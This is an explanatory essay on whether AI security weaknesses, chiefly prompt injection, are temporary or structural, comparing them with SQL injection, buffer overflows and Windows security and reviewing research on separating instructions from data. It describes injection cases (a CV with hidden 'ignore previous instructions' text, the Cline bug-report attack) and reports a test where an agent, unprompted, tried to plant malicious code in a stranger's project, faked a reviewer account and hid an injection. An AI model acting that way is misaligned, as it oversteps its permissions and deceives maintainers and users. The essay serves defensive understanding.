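# Are AI security problems growing pains or structural, and can security practice keep pace with AI adoption?

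## What the two sides claim

AI security means protecting AI systems from attackers and protecting everyone else from the damage those systems can do. People in the field mostly agree that it is in poor shape but disagree about why. The growing-pains view is that the problems belong to an early stage and will shrink as tools, standards and habits mature. The structural view is that the central weakness comes from how engineers build current AI systems, so maturity alone will not remove it. A related complaint is that companies adopt AI faster than they secure it. The resulting adoption gap is the difference between how much AI an organisation uses and how much of that use its security measures cover.

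### From language model to agent

A language model takes in text and produces more text. On its own it can do nothing else. To make an AI agent out of it, developers wrap the model in ordinary software that looks for requests in the model's output, such as a request to open a web page or run a command. The software carries out the request and feeds the result back to the model as further text, the model produces its next request, and the loop runs until the task is done. The US government's working definition, in NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), has the same two parts: at least one generative model, and "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools. (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology.)

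Max Corbridge, an ethical hacker whose company sells agent security, explained the difference between a chatbot and an agent on the podcast SE Radio, using the example of a trip from London to Zurich. A chatbot can look up the flights, while an agent can book them if it has access to the flight-search service and the customer's bank. An agent therefore comes with permissions to read certain files, use certain accounts and make certain payments. The easiest arrangement for a company is to give the agent all the permissions of the employee it works for, but anyone who can steer the agent can then use those permissions too.

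Prompt injection steers a language model by getting it to follow instructions in text it was given only to process. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives an example from recruitment. A recruiter's system gives a model a CV and asks whether the CV meets the requirements for a job. One candidate has put hidden text in the file, telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. The model receives the recruiter's request and the candidate's instructions as one run of text, and may act on the candidate's.

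The candidate had no direct access to the recruiter's system, so this is an indirect prompt injection, in which the instructions arrive through content the system fetches or receives, such as a CV, a web page or an email. The harm depends on the model's permissions. If the model can only score CVs, the recruiter wastes an hour on a bad interview, but if it can also send mail and open personnel files, the candidate can use it to do those things too. Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies because nothing inside them separates instructions from data.

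### Three kinds of failure

AI security problems include more than prompt injection. In some incidents, an attacker exploits an AI system. In others, an attacker uses AI against a victim who may not use AI at all. Sometimes an AI system breaks into another system without anyone telling it to.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) recounts on his blog that Cline, a coding-assistant project, had an AI agent sort bug reports that anyone could file. The researcher Adnan Khan found that an attacker could use the title of a report alone to make the agent install software of their choosing, and could then steal the keys for publishing new versions of Cline. The project was slow to act on Khan's warning, and an anonymous attacker published a tampered version, which did little harm. Willison also describes how people took over well-known Instagram accounts by asking Meta's support chatbot to link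 the accounts to a new email address. He doubts that this counts as prompt injection, because Meta had given the chatbot the power to complete account recoveries. Fixing a mistake like that takes no scientific advance, so not every exploited AI system is evidence for the structural view.

Phil Venables worries more about attackers using AI than about the vulnerabilities themselves. Venables was Google Cloud's first chief information security officer and now invests in security companies. In Alice's *The Former Google Cloud CISO's Take on AI*, a podcast interview from mid-2026, he says most organisations have weak spots that nobody has attacked because attackers lacked the time and people. With AI they can run ten or a hundred times as many attacks, a problem that would remain even if prompt injection were completely solved.

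For intrusion without orders, the clearest case on Willison's blog comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute. In July 2026 the institute tested the hacking skills of AI agents and found that in 19 of 122 attempts the agents had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet. In the most serious case Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, tried to get malicious code into a stranger's open-source project, and created a second account, posing as a human reviewer, to vouch for the code. The attempts failed. The institute had given the agents internet access on purpose and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking, which makes the result less surprising, but no attacker had deceived the agents. (The kinds can mix: the same agent hid a prompt injection in a bug report, aimed at other people's coding agents.)

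NIST made these distinctions too. It asked the public about attacks on agents and about uncompromised models that do damage, and told respondents to leave out the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks. The structural view, in its strict form, is about exploited AI, so an argument that goes from "prompt injection has no cure" to "AI will make everyone less secure" has moved to a different question.

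### Three questions that people run together

The question of whether AI security problems will fade combines at least three questions, and a person can consistently answer yes to one and no to another.

One question is whether the weakness has a cure, meaning a change after which data could never pass for an instruction, whatever the attacker wrote. Programmers have such a remedy for SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Evidence for a cure would be a defence that survives adaptive attacks, which are tailored to that defence, or a new kind of model that keeps instructions and data apart. Evidence against a cure would be a long run of defences that do well against a fixed list of known attacks but fail when the attacker adapts, especially if theory explains why they fail.

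A falling attack success rate, the share of test attempts that make the system do what the attacker wants, is harder to interpret. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, relays test results for two successive Anthropic models. A single attempt succeeded 0.5% of the time against the older model and 0.2% against the newer one. Within fifteen attempts, the attacker succeeded 5.5% and 2.0% of the time, respectively. Someone who holds the growing-pains view will see the rate as heading toward zero. Someone who holds the structural view will point out that allowing fifteen attempts raised the attacker's chances against the newer model tenfold, and that real attackers choose how many attempts to make.

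Security practice could catch up with AI adoption even without a cure for the underlying problems, just as banks stay in business without having abolished fraud. It could also fail to catch up even if a cure existed, because companies might not install it or might keep giving new powers to agents that nobody watches. Practice is catching up if the adoption gap narrows from year to year and the number of incidents for a given amount of AI use falls. Repeated mistakes with well-known remedies would show that it is not. Much of this evidence does not exist yet. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads Stanford's Trustworthy AI Research Lab, acknowledged in Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* (2026) that there are no large long-run studies of whether organisations with detailed technical security frameworks suffer fewer incidents than those with general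 governance rules. He said the field is too young for such a comparison.

If companies change only after a costly disaster, warnings and harmless demonstrations should pile up while they ship the same designs, and a rush of reform should follow a large loss. If change doesn't require a disaster, companies should give up useful features before anyone has been hurt. There is a little evidence of the second pattern. In June 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began rolling out an optional "Lockdown Mode" that limits ChatGPT's outbound network requests, so that a deceived model has fewer ways to send private data to an attacker. Willison inferred that the default settings offer less protection. A large loss would not settle whether change requires a disaster either, and it would be informative only once people knew what kind of failure caused it and what companies did differently afterwards.

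### Who holds what

Venables is the best-known voice for the growing-pains view. Boldstart's *We’re building AI security on the fly* quotes him telling a panel at the 2025 RSA security conference, "It's like the beginning of the web." He also compared the moment with the beginnings of mobile and cloud computing, and said, "Everybody's still building the frameworks." The phrase "we'll figure it out" is often repeated with these remarks, but it is the reporter's paraphrase.

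In the later interview with Alice, Venables explained the comparison. Around 2000, companies had browsers, web servers and firewalls, but no settled pattern for connecting them. The patterns took years to settle, and companies then built security on top of them. He expects agents to go the same way, and thinks security will not stabilise until a few common designs emerge. His view doesn't rely on a cure, because he assumes that models behave unpredictably and wants hard limits outside the model, like the circuit breakers that banks put on high-speed trading programs. If organisations stick to such first principles, he says, "everything will be fine." He therefore thinks that security practice can keep pace, and that companies can work around the question of a cure. As an investor in security start-ups, he has reason to find the problem both serious and soluble.

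Steve Newman chose a less comforting precedent in *We’re In the Windows 95 Era of AI Agent Security*, an essay from the second half of 2025 in the newsletter Second Thoughts. Windows 95 let any program do anything to any file, because thousands of older programs depended on this. Microsoft and the antivirus companies could only block one trick at a time. Early viruses attached themselves to the end of a program file, so antivirus software began to check whether files had grown. The Chernobyl virus then hid its code in unused gaps inside the file. Microsoft never repaired the design. Instead, it built a different operating system, Windows NT, and spent years moving its customers to it.

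So far the story supports the growing-pains view, since the move did eventually happen. But Newman worries that AI has no comparable secure design to move to. In 1995 engineers already knew how to design a secure operating system. With AI, he writes, "We don't know how to do that," and he means even in principle. He grants that researchers have published safer designs for agents, but he thinks these either restrict what the agent can do or only make the attacker work harder. When he wrote the essay, he knew of no real attacks outside researchers' tests and a few clumsy tricks with hidden text. He predicted that this would change, and the Cline case has since been a real attack.

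The Economist's September 2025 article "Why AI systems might never be secure" states the structural view bluntly in its headline and gives pessimistic answers to all three questions. Willison (2025), writing under the same title, called it the clearest explanation he had seen in a mainstream publication. The article builds on his idea of a "lethal trifecta", which holds that an AI system becomes dangerous when it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out. As a mild example of early harm, it cites the delivery firm DPD, which switched off a customer-service bot in January 2024 after customers found that it would swear on request. "We've not yet had millions of dollars stolen because of this," Willison told the magazine, and he feared that nobody would take the risk seriously until such a theft happened. The Economist added that the industry was meanwhile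 releasing tools with the whole trifecta built in.

Few people are that consistent, and The Economist was not. About a week later it published a second article, which compared AI developers to the engineers of Victorian England, who built great works with iron of uncertain quality. Willison, in *How to stop AI’s “lethal trifecta”*, liked the piece much less than the first but mostly agreed with its argument that software built on language models needs tolerances and redundancy, as bridges do.

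Willison's position has shifted with the evidence. In June 2026, after a public challenge in which some 6,000 emails failed to get a secret out of an AI assistant, he wrote that the developers' training appeared to make such attacks "much harder to pull off." He still advised against using a model wherever a successful injection could do irreversible damage. In August, Anthropic reported that none of 720 injection attempts had succeeded against recent models in its coding agent. Willison had predicted that coding agents would have their equivalent of the Challenger space shuttle disaster in 2026. He now wrote that he "would dearly like to be proved wrong" and asked for more independent tests.

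Schneier, a veteran security writer, combines both views. He writes that preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case, but that "we are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases." A reader objected that nobody has proved the impossibility, and that a different architecture might escape it. The objection has some force, but the structural view only requires that prevention be impossible for today's models, not for every possible model. OpenAI's position is much like Schneier's. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI's post about its AI browser, compares prompt injection to scams, which are likewise "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". TechRadar's *OpenAI says it's had to protect its Atlas AI browser* also quotes the next sentence, in which OpenAI is optimistic about reducing the real-world risk over time.

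Government guidance also contains both views. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) tells organisations to start with low-risk tasks and assume that agents may behave unexpectedly "until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature", as quoted in Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*. The word "until" fits the growing-pains view. But five months earlier the NCSC, which the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services* lists as a partner, had published David C's warning that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated. He tells companies to manage it as a residual risk, meaning one that remains after all chosen protections are in place. The two documents are compatible if security practice can mature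 while prompt injection remains possible.

Both sides compare AI with the early web. Corbridge recalls that SQL injection was everywhere then and adoption was far ahead of security, and he calls prompt injection a flaw that the leading AI companies themselves consider unsolvable. Trent (2026), in *We Are Building AI Agents Faster Than We Can Secure Them*, argues that the industry is repeating the mistakes it made with cloud computing, only faster. Venables emphasizes that the earlier problems came under control, while Trent points to how much data leaked first.

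## How earlier software security problems were brought under control

The growing-pains view rests largely on precedent. The early web and Windows were insecure, and engineers eventually made both tolerably secure. Whether the same will happen with AI depends on why it took so long. Each old problem has four dates to compare: when it was first described publicly, when a working fix appeared, when that fix became the default, and when the problem became rare. If most of the years went into spreading a known fix rather than finding one, the delay was of a kind that a maturing industry can be expected to overcome.

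### SQL injection

SQL is the language in which programs give commands to databases. What may be the first public description of SQL injection came from rain.forest.puppy (1998), in *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities*, an article that the hacker magazine Phrack published on Christmas Day. The author, whose real name is Jeff Forristal, used a telephone directory as an example. A visitor to a web page enters a number and the page looks up the name. In Python, the vulnerable code comes down to one line:

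```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM phonetable WHERE phone = " + phonenum)
```

The program glues whatever the visitor typed onto the end of its own command. If the visitor types `5551212`, the database returns one entry. If the visitor types `5551212 SELECT * FROM table1`, Microsoft's SQL Server sees two commands and runs both, and the second fetches a table that has nothing to do with phone numbers. The parameterised version looks almost the same:

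```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM phonetable WHERE phone = ?", [phonenum])
```

Here the program sends the database the command and the visitor's text separately. The database works out what the command does before it replaces the question mark with the visitor's text, so the text can no longer add a command. If someone types a command into the form, the database treats it as a phone number and finds no match. This holds for every possible input, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. Removing suspicious characters from the input gives no such guarantee. CISA and FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency and the federal police, calls that approach brittle.

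A colleague of Forristal's had reported the flaw to Microsoft, which replied that it was not a problem. Forristal's article already recommended the fix, which was to pass the visitor's input to the database as parameters, but this took a few years to become convenient. MySQL, a popular free database, added support for parameterised queries in 2004, and web frameworks such as Django, first released in 2005, build them for the programmer.

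Attackers were also slow to exploit SQL injection. Forristal recalls in eSecurity Planet's *How Was SQL Injection Discovered* that few websites used a full SQL Server database in the late 1990s, so there was little to attack. In eWeek's *An Unpleasant Anniversary* (2009), Tom Cross of IBM's security research group said that criminals had learned to use it widely only in the previous year or year and a half. The Pwnie Awards, a satirical security prize, noted a surge of automated attacks that had reportedly compromised more than half a million websites.

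According to David C of the NCSC, SQL injection peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few were protected against it. A decade of break-ins and leaks then led to better defaults, and such attacks are now rare in websites.

Vulnerability data support only part of this account. *Tracking Software Security Topics* (2024) found that reports of SQL injection fell sharply after 2009 in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software flaws. But *CVE Breadcrumbs* (2025) cites a study covering 2011 to 2020 in which SQL injection consistently ranked as the most dangerous type of weakness. MITRE, which runs the catalogue, ranked it second in its *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), up from third the year before. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) reports that the number of SQL injection records grew by almost 1,000 in a year.

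Most of the contradiction comes from what the catalogue counts. MITRE's *Vulnerability Type Distributions in CVE* explains that the catalogue covers software that people distribute and leaves out code written for a single website, whereas David C's claim is about websites. The catalogue has also come to include many flaws in small add-ons. The Stack reports that Patchstack, a company that examines plugins for the website software WordPress, registered 7,007 of the record 48,185 flaws published in 2025, more than any other organisation.

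Counting only flaws that attackers have used gives a different ranking. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* analyses 182 of them, and SQL injection is not in the top ten. That is good news, but a single flaw can still do enormous damage. In 2023, nearly 25 years after the remedy for SQL injection was published, a criminal group used the technique against MOVEit, a file-transfer product made by Progress Software. The attacks affected 2,769 organisations and almost 95 million people, according to figures in Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024).

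### Buffer overflows

A buffer is a stretch of memory that a program sets aside for data, such as a name of up to 64 characters. In the programming language C, a program that doesn't check the length of its input can copy 200 characters into that space. The extra characters overwrite neighbouring memory, which may hold the address of the instruction the program will run next. An attacker who chooses those characters carefully can replace that address and make the program run code that arrived with the data. Cowan, Wagle and colleagues point out in *Buffer Overflows* that attackers prefer programs with high privileges, because whoever controls such a program may control the whole computer.

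The buffer overflow problem is much older than the web. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Buffer Overflows and History* (2008) quotes a 1972 planning study by James P. Anderson, which warned that a user could inject code and "seize control of the machine." In 1988 the Morris worm, one of the first to spread across the internet, used an overflow to get into other computers. In 1996 Elias Levy, under the name Aleph One, published step-by-step instructions for the attack.

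*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) dates the main defences. In 1998 StackGuard introduced the stack canary, a known value placed next to the return address. The program stops if the value has changed. In 2003 the chip maker AMD added a way to mark memory as non-executable, so that the processor won't run anything stored there, and operating systems widely supported it from 2004. Address randomisation puts parts of a program in unpredictable places in memory, so that an attacker doesn't know which address to write.

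Attackers got around all three defences. They read canaries and addresses out of leaked memory, and where they could not run their own code, they chained together pieces of the program's existing code. Each defence still made attacks harder, and together they made them much harder. Pant and colleagues count about three decades from discovery to a mature set of defences.

Some defences against buffer overflows already existed during those decades. The blog post *Buffer Overflows* (2015), on the paper by Cowan and colleagues, reports that many older computers kept their data areas non-executable, and that later designers gave this up to improve performance. Memory-safe languages, which prevent a program from writing outside its buffers, were also available. Java dates from 1995, three years before StackGuard. But programmers lacked a remedy for the enormous amount of C code they already had.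 Checking that code by hand was expensive and unreliable. The same post mentions an overflow found in lprm, a small printing program, after an audit had looked specifically for such flaws.

Buffer overflows also did not become rare, so it is fair to call them contained but not solved. MITRE ranked them first every year until 2005, when web application flaws overtook them, partly because web flaws multiplied. Overflows still ranked first in operating-system vendors' advisories. *Tracking Software Security Topics* found a slow decline in overflows after 2009 and a new rise in 2015 and 2016. In 2025, writing outside the bounds of a buffer ranked fifth on MITRE's general list and third among the flaws that attackers used. Three more kinds of overflow joined the general list that year, but only because MITRE had changed its way of counting.

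### Windows

Windows 95 left every file open to every program. The remedy was the move to Windows NT, which Newman describes in Second Thoughts. The delay was almost entirely a matter of slow adoption, since Windows NT had gone on sale in 1993, two years before Windows 95. Microsoft still sold the open design to home users, and the Chernobyl virus later infected an estimated sixty million computers. The migration lasted until Windows XP, which belongs to the NT line, became the usual choice in the 2000s. Even then, XP gave home users administrator rights by default, so a program they started by mistake could still alter nearly everything. Microsoft tightened that default with Windows Vista in 2007.

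A sounder operating system did little to protect computers when the programs running on it had security flaws. In July 2001 the Code Red worm infected some 359,000 computers through a flaw in Microsoft's web server, which ran on the NT line. On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates sent all employees a memo on what he called Trustworthy Computing. When new features and security conflict, he wrote, "we need to choose security." The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed the memo in full and remarked that Microsoft had needed years of public humiliation before it stopped its mail program, Outlook, from launching malicious attachments automatically.

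In response to the memo, 7,000 Microsoft programmers stopped development in February 2002 for security training, according to USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)*. The company later built security checks into each stage of development, a process it called the Security Development Lifecycle. These measures took time to work. In January 2003 the SQL Slammer worm, which despite its name used a buffer overflow, infected most of its 75,000 victims within ten minutes. Microsoft had published the patch six months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. Ten years after the memo, Silicon UK's *Microsoft’s Trustworthy Computing* reported that experts inside and outside the company agreed that Windows had become considerably harder to break into.

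### Finding a fix and spreading it

| | SQL injection | Buffer overflows | Windows 95's open design |
|---|---|---|---|
| First public description | 1998 | 1972 | No single date; viruses were a serious problem by about 1990 |
| Fix that works | 1998, in MySQL from 2004 | Partial fixes from 1998; memory-safe languages for new code | 1993 (Windows NT) |
| Fix as the default | From about 2005, in web frameworks | From about 2004 for non-executable memory; unfinished for memory-safe languages | 2001 to 2007 (Windows XP, then Vista) |
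| Problem rare | In websites, some time after 2010; not in packaged software | Not yet | No clear date; much reduced by 2012 |

For SQL injection and Windows, spreading the fix took longer than finding it, by a decade or more. Buffer overflows may be an exception, because 26 years passed between Anderson's warning and StackGuard. However, the fix still has not spread everywhere after more than twenty further years, and if Java counts as the fix, spreading it has also taken longer than finding it.

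Disasters probably sped up security improvements in Windows. Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* (2012) says that three outbreaks, Code Red, Nimda and "I Love You", led Gates to write his memo on security. At the time, a Microsoft spokesman had told Reuters that the memo did not respond to any particular attack (*Gates Calls For New Focus On Security*, 2002). The memo itself is closer to the 2012 account, since it mentions the previous year's viruses and a protection programme that Microsoft had launched that autumn, soon after Code Red.

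Microsoft also had a plan available. In the company's *Celebrating 20 Years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022), the engineer Michael Howard recalls presenting to Gates for two hours in December 2001 and leaving him a copy of *Writing Secure Code*, which Howard had co-written. Gates emailed the following Monday to say he had read it and loved it.

The Morris worm is the counterexample. It frightened people who ran networked computers in 1988 and led to the founding of an emergency response centre, but StackGuard came ten years later. The Shostack + Friends Blog credits the defences to Aleph One's open discussion of the technique, which came two years before StackGuard and harmed nobody by itself. SQL injection fits the Windows pattern better, since reports dropped after the mass attacks, though the timing alone doesn't prove that the attacks caused the drop. In these cases damage seems to have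 hurried people into adopting a fix that already existed, but it did much less where no convenient fix was available.

### Which precedent fits AI

This history gives the growing-pains view a good deal of support. SQL injection became rare in websites because tools improved, even though the largest vendor had dismissed the problem and most programmers had never studied it. The history of buffer overflows suggests that a complete cure may not be necessary, because several imperfect defences together can make attacks difficult enough that the remaining risk is tolerable. Venables expects roughly the same for agents. Some AI failures, such as the Instagram takeovers through Meta's support chatbot, are clearly the same kind of problem as SQL injection.

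Prompt injection fits this pattern less well. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection whatever the attacker writes, and David C doubts that language models can have an equivalent. He therefore calls the comparison with SQL injection dangerous, because developers who believe it will look for a fix to install and then consider the problem solved. But he thinks a similar wave of breaches may follow as companies build AI into most of their applications, much as they once did with SQL.

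Pant and colleagues prefer the comparison with buffer overflows, which also arise because code and data share one space. In their comparison, filters for malicious prompts correspond to canaries and address randomisation. Non-executable memory corresponds to a proposed model architecture that keeps instructions and data apart, and the counterpart of memory-safe languages is an open question. They present this as an illustration, not as part of their mathematical argument. Researchers identified prompt injection in about 2022, so the same three decades would end in the early 2050s. One case is a weak basis for a forecast, and AI research moves faster than computer security did in the 1970s. Still, anyone who cites the history of software as a reason for calm should say which of these timetables they mean.

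In *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Tallam (2026) partly accepts the analogy with SQL injection, but argues that a complete cure for prompt injection would leave a second problem unsolved. Suppose one agent reads dataset X, another reads dataset Y, and a third combines the results for a user. Each step may be permitted while the combined answer reveals something the user has no right to know. Tallam sees no single technique that would solve this problem the way parameterised queries solved SQL injection. There is some support for this concern in ordinary software, where missing authorisation, a program's failure to check whether someone may do what they ask, rose from ninth to fourth place on MITRE's list in 2025.

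The choice of precedents weakens the historical argument, because people who want to show that security problems fade tend to pick problems that faded. *A Historical and Statistical Study of the Software Vulnerability Landscape* (2021) examined the whole catalogue of software vulnerabilities from 2005 to 2019 and found that a few types dominated throughout and that very little changed.

Cross-site scripting, in which text that an outsider submits to a web page runs as code in other visitors' browsers, is a good example. It was the most frequently reported flaw in 2005 and 2006, and it was again at the top of MITRE's list in 2025, with over 8,000 of the year's 48,185 entries, many of them for WordPress plugins. Programmers have known for decades how to prevent it. One difficulty, which MITRE described in its analysis of the 2006 figures, is that every input is a possible way in, so a single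 lapse can leave an otherwise careful program vulnerable.

Phishing, in which a fraudster poses as someone's bank or boss and asks for a password or a payment, has lasted for a different reason. People have done this by email since the 1990s, and no one has found a way to recognise a fraudulent request from its wording, because the fraudster can copy a genuine one word for word. Companies reduce the losses by filtering mail, training staff, requiring a second signature on large payments and using login methods that fail on a fake site, but the attacks continue.

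Prompt injection looks more like phishing than like SQL injection, because the agent has to read text from strangers to do its job and the attack is text that persuades it. OpenAI has compared prompt injection against its browser to scams. The comparison is imperfect. A developer can protect all of a model's users at once by retraining it, which no employer can do with office workers. But an attacker can often practise on the same model thousands of times before approaching a victim, and a text that works may work on every copy. Fraud is the realistic precedent unless systems enforce a separation between instructions and untrusted text, either inside the model or around it, which would put prompt injection in the same group as buffer overflows.

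## Why language models confuse instructions with data

How a language model processes its input determines whether engineers can enforce such a separation inside it. The NCSC's example of the recruiter and the CV is simple enough to trace in full.

### One prompt, step by step

The recruiter's software combines the instruction and the CV, which contains the candidate's hidden order, into one text. It puts markers around each part to show its role, such as user message or outside document. A program called a tokenizer then splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token its number in a fixed vocabulary.

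The model looks up that number in a table to get a vector, a list of several thousand numbers that represents the token. The table has one entry per token, so "approve" gets the same vector whether the recruiter or the candidate wrote it.

The vectors then pass through dozens of layers, which mix information between positions by a process called attention. In each layer, a number of attention heads give every earlier position a weight and add up the information there in proportion. Pant and colleagues write this sum in two parts, which in simplified form are:

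new vector = Σ (weight × trusted content) + Σ (weight × untrusted content)

An ordinary model never computes the two parts separately. It adds everything up at once, and the new vector has no field that records how much came from the candidate. After the last layer, the model gives a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one, and the process repeats. If the model can use tools, it generates a request to send an email in the same way.

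The role markers do have some effect, because developers train their models to give a user's message more authority than an outside document. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured the size of that effect. The researchers wrapped identical web text in different markers and trained simple classifiers to identify the marker from the model's internal vectors alone. They then ran the classifiers on a short conversation about gardening. On average, the classifiers gave passages of the model's own reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning. That figure was 83% when the researchers removed all the markers, and 85% when they marked the whole conversation as the user's words. In this conversation, the model's internal representation of where a text came from depended far more on the text's style than on its marker.

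This is bad for security because the attacker controls the style, even though the application controls the markers. Ye and colleagues found that, of 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, 2% succeeded where the classifiers showed the least confusion about the source, and 70% where they showed the most.

### Why the NCSC expects no complete fix

The NCSC's public position on prompt injection became more pessimistic between 2023 and 2025. In August 2023, Martin R wrote in *Thinking about the security of AI systems* that "at present" no failsafe measure would remove the risk, which left open the possibility of a later one. He advised developers to put a rules-based system on top of the model to block damaging actions. By December 2025, David C was warning that a failsafe measure may never appear. He writes that people first reported prompt injection as a form of command execution, but that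 the problem has turned out to be more fundamental.

He argues that every successful fix for an older injection flaw relies on a distinction already built into the machine. Parameterised queries work because a database executes commands and stores values as separate operations. Some ARM processors similarly tag memory with its purpose and enforce the tag. A language model has only one operation, predicting the next token from all the text so far. Developers can train it to favour instructions over data, or highlight which part is data, but they are adding a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

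A programmer can fix an ordinary confused deputy by making it check who it is acting for before it uses its privileges. A language model has no reliable record of who it is acting for, which is why David C calls it "inherently confusable".

The argument shows that the distinction between instructions and data isn't built into language models, but not that a model can't learn it. David C's "may never" is therefore a weaker claim than "cannot". Grammar isn't built in either, and models rarely make grammatical mistakes. But a rare grammatical mistake is harmless, whereas an attacker looks for the rare input on which a learned distinction fails.

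### The inseparability theorem

In June 2026 Pant and colleagues tried to turn this suspicion into a proof. They begin with a property that they call Semantic-Faithful Control. It concerns a model's control decisions, such as whether to refuse a request, call a tool or write something to memory. Let *s* be the trusted instructions, and let *u* and *u′* be two untrusted texts with the same meaning for the task. The property requires that

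if *u* ≡ *u′*, then C(*s*, *u*) = C(*s*, *u′*)

where C stands for the probabilities of the various control decisions. A CV may influence the decision through what it says about the candidate. Adding a meaningless string of characters to it should change nothing. Current models violate this, since researchers have published nearly meaningless strings that turn a refusal into compliance.

The proof has three parts, and the one with a formula in it concerns the source of a text. Suppose someone sees one of the model's internal vectors and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text. If both are equally likely beforehand, even the best possible guesser makes errors at the rate

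P = ½(1 − TV)

TV is the total variation distance between the two groups of vectors. It is 0 if trusted and untrusted text produce the same vectors equally often, so the guesser does no better than chance. It is 1 if the groups don't overlap, so the guesser is never wrong. At TV = 0.98, the groups barely overlap, and the guesser's error rate is ½ × (1 − 0.98) = 1%.

An error rate of 1% would be very good for a spam filter, but it is an average over the text that usually arrives, and an attacker can write text that falls in the overlap. Pant and colleagues therefore add a version in which the attacker chooses the untrusted text to make TV as small as possible.

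Another part of the proof uses the attention sum. Untrusted text must contribute to the vectors that produce the model's control decisions, because a model that gave a CV no weight could not answer questions about it. The remaining part concerns training. Paraphrase, translation, unusual encodings and added characters give endless ways to write the same thing. Developers can train a model on only finitely many of them, and nothing in the architecture guarantees that it will treat the rest the same way. Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism working entirely inside the shared pipeline can guarantee Semantic-Faithful Control.

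### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show how hard or expensive a successful attack is, which is what most companies need to know. For example, in the paper's own small experiment, Pant and colleagues tried five well-known types of injection on two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and both models refused all five. The injected text still changed the length and wording of the refusals, so it was reaching the relevant computation.

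The part about guessing the source also depends on Pant and colleagues' assumption that the vectors for trusted and untrusted text overlap somewhat in a model's deeper layers. Overlap is certain for the vectors that come straight from the lookup table, because instructions and ordinary messages share words. Depending on the tokenizer, between 61.5% and 82.3% of the tokens in a large collection of system prompts also appeared in users' messages. But the model's decision depends on the vectors in deeper layers, which also reflect context, including the role markers. Training could in principle separate trusted and untrusted text completely in those layers.

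They support the assumption with measurements from Llama 3.1 8B. The distance between system prompts and user messages was 0.61 at the start, rose to 0.91 at layer 8 and fell to 0.76 by the last layer. However, these numbers can't go into the formula because they are maximum mean discrepancies, and the formula uses a different measure. Two groups can have a moderate discrepancy and still not overlap at all. The gardening experiment by Ye and colleagues is better evidence of confusion deep inside real models, though it doesn't prove that every model of this type must have it.

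The argument has two further logical weaknesses. First, the proof starts from the premise that training can't certify a model's behaviour on every wording and concludes that the behaviour fails on some wording, but the premise only establishes the lack of a guarantee. The same premise holds for any system that learns from examples, including one that happens never to make a mistake. Second, Semantic-Faithful Control is not quite the same as resistance to prompt injection, because a model that obeyed the candidate's hidden order in every possible wording would satisfy the equation. The property should be read only as a minimum requirement, which is how Pant and colleagues present it.

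The theorem also explicitly exempts several designs. One has separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, which interact only through a narrow interface. Another has typed attention, in which the architecture prevents untrusted positions from feeding into control decisions. A third leaves those decisions to a policy engine outside the model. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) reaches a similarly limited result about wrappers, which are software that rewrites prompts before they reach the model. A wrapper that treats similar prompts similarly and passes safe prompts through unchanged can't make every output safe. That result doesn't cover changes to the model's architecture either, or systems that can reject a prompt.

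So both proofs apply to today's usual designs, and neither shows that a better design is impossible.

### Models that keep the two apart

In June 2026, *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* still listed labelled regions of the prompt and source-aware attention as open research directions. According to the survey, the difficulty is making the labels effective "rather than merely decorative." The application can usually identify the source of each piece of text, so it can attach a label that no outsider can forge. Researchers have tried several ways of making the model act on that label.

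*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes the lookup step by rotating the vector of every data token by 90 degrees, two numbers at a time, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x). "Approve" in the CV then has a different vector from "approve" in the recruiter's instruction. The researchers trained the models on ordinary tasks without showing them any attacks. To measure separation, they placed a stray command either among the instructions or in the data, and gave a model credit for carrying it out among the instructions but not in the data. Scores were 12 to 44 percentage points higher than for the same models using ordinary markers.

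ASIDE reduced the average success rate of prompt injection attacks from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. Pant and colleagues cite it as an early instance of the separation their theorem requires, but more than a quarter of attacks still succeeded on the second benchmark, so an unforgeable label is not enough. The model still has to learn what the label means, and attention still mixes the rotated vectors with the rest.

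One possible reason is that the label fades as it passes through the model's layers. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2025) therefore adds the label again at intermediate layers. Compared with earlier methods, this reduced the success rate of attacks calculated from the model's own internals by a factor of 1.6 to 9.2.

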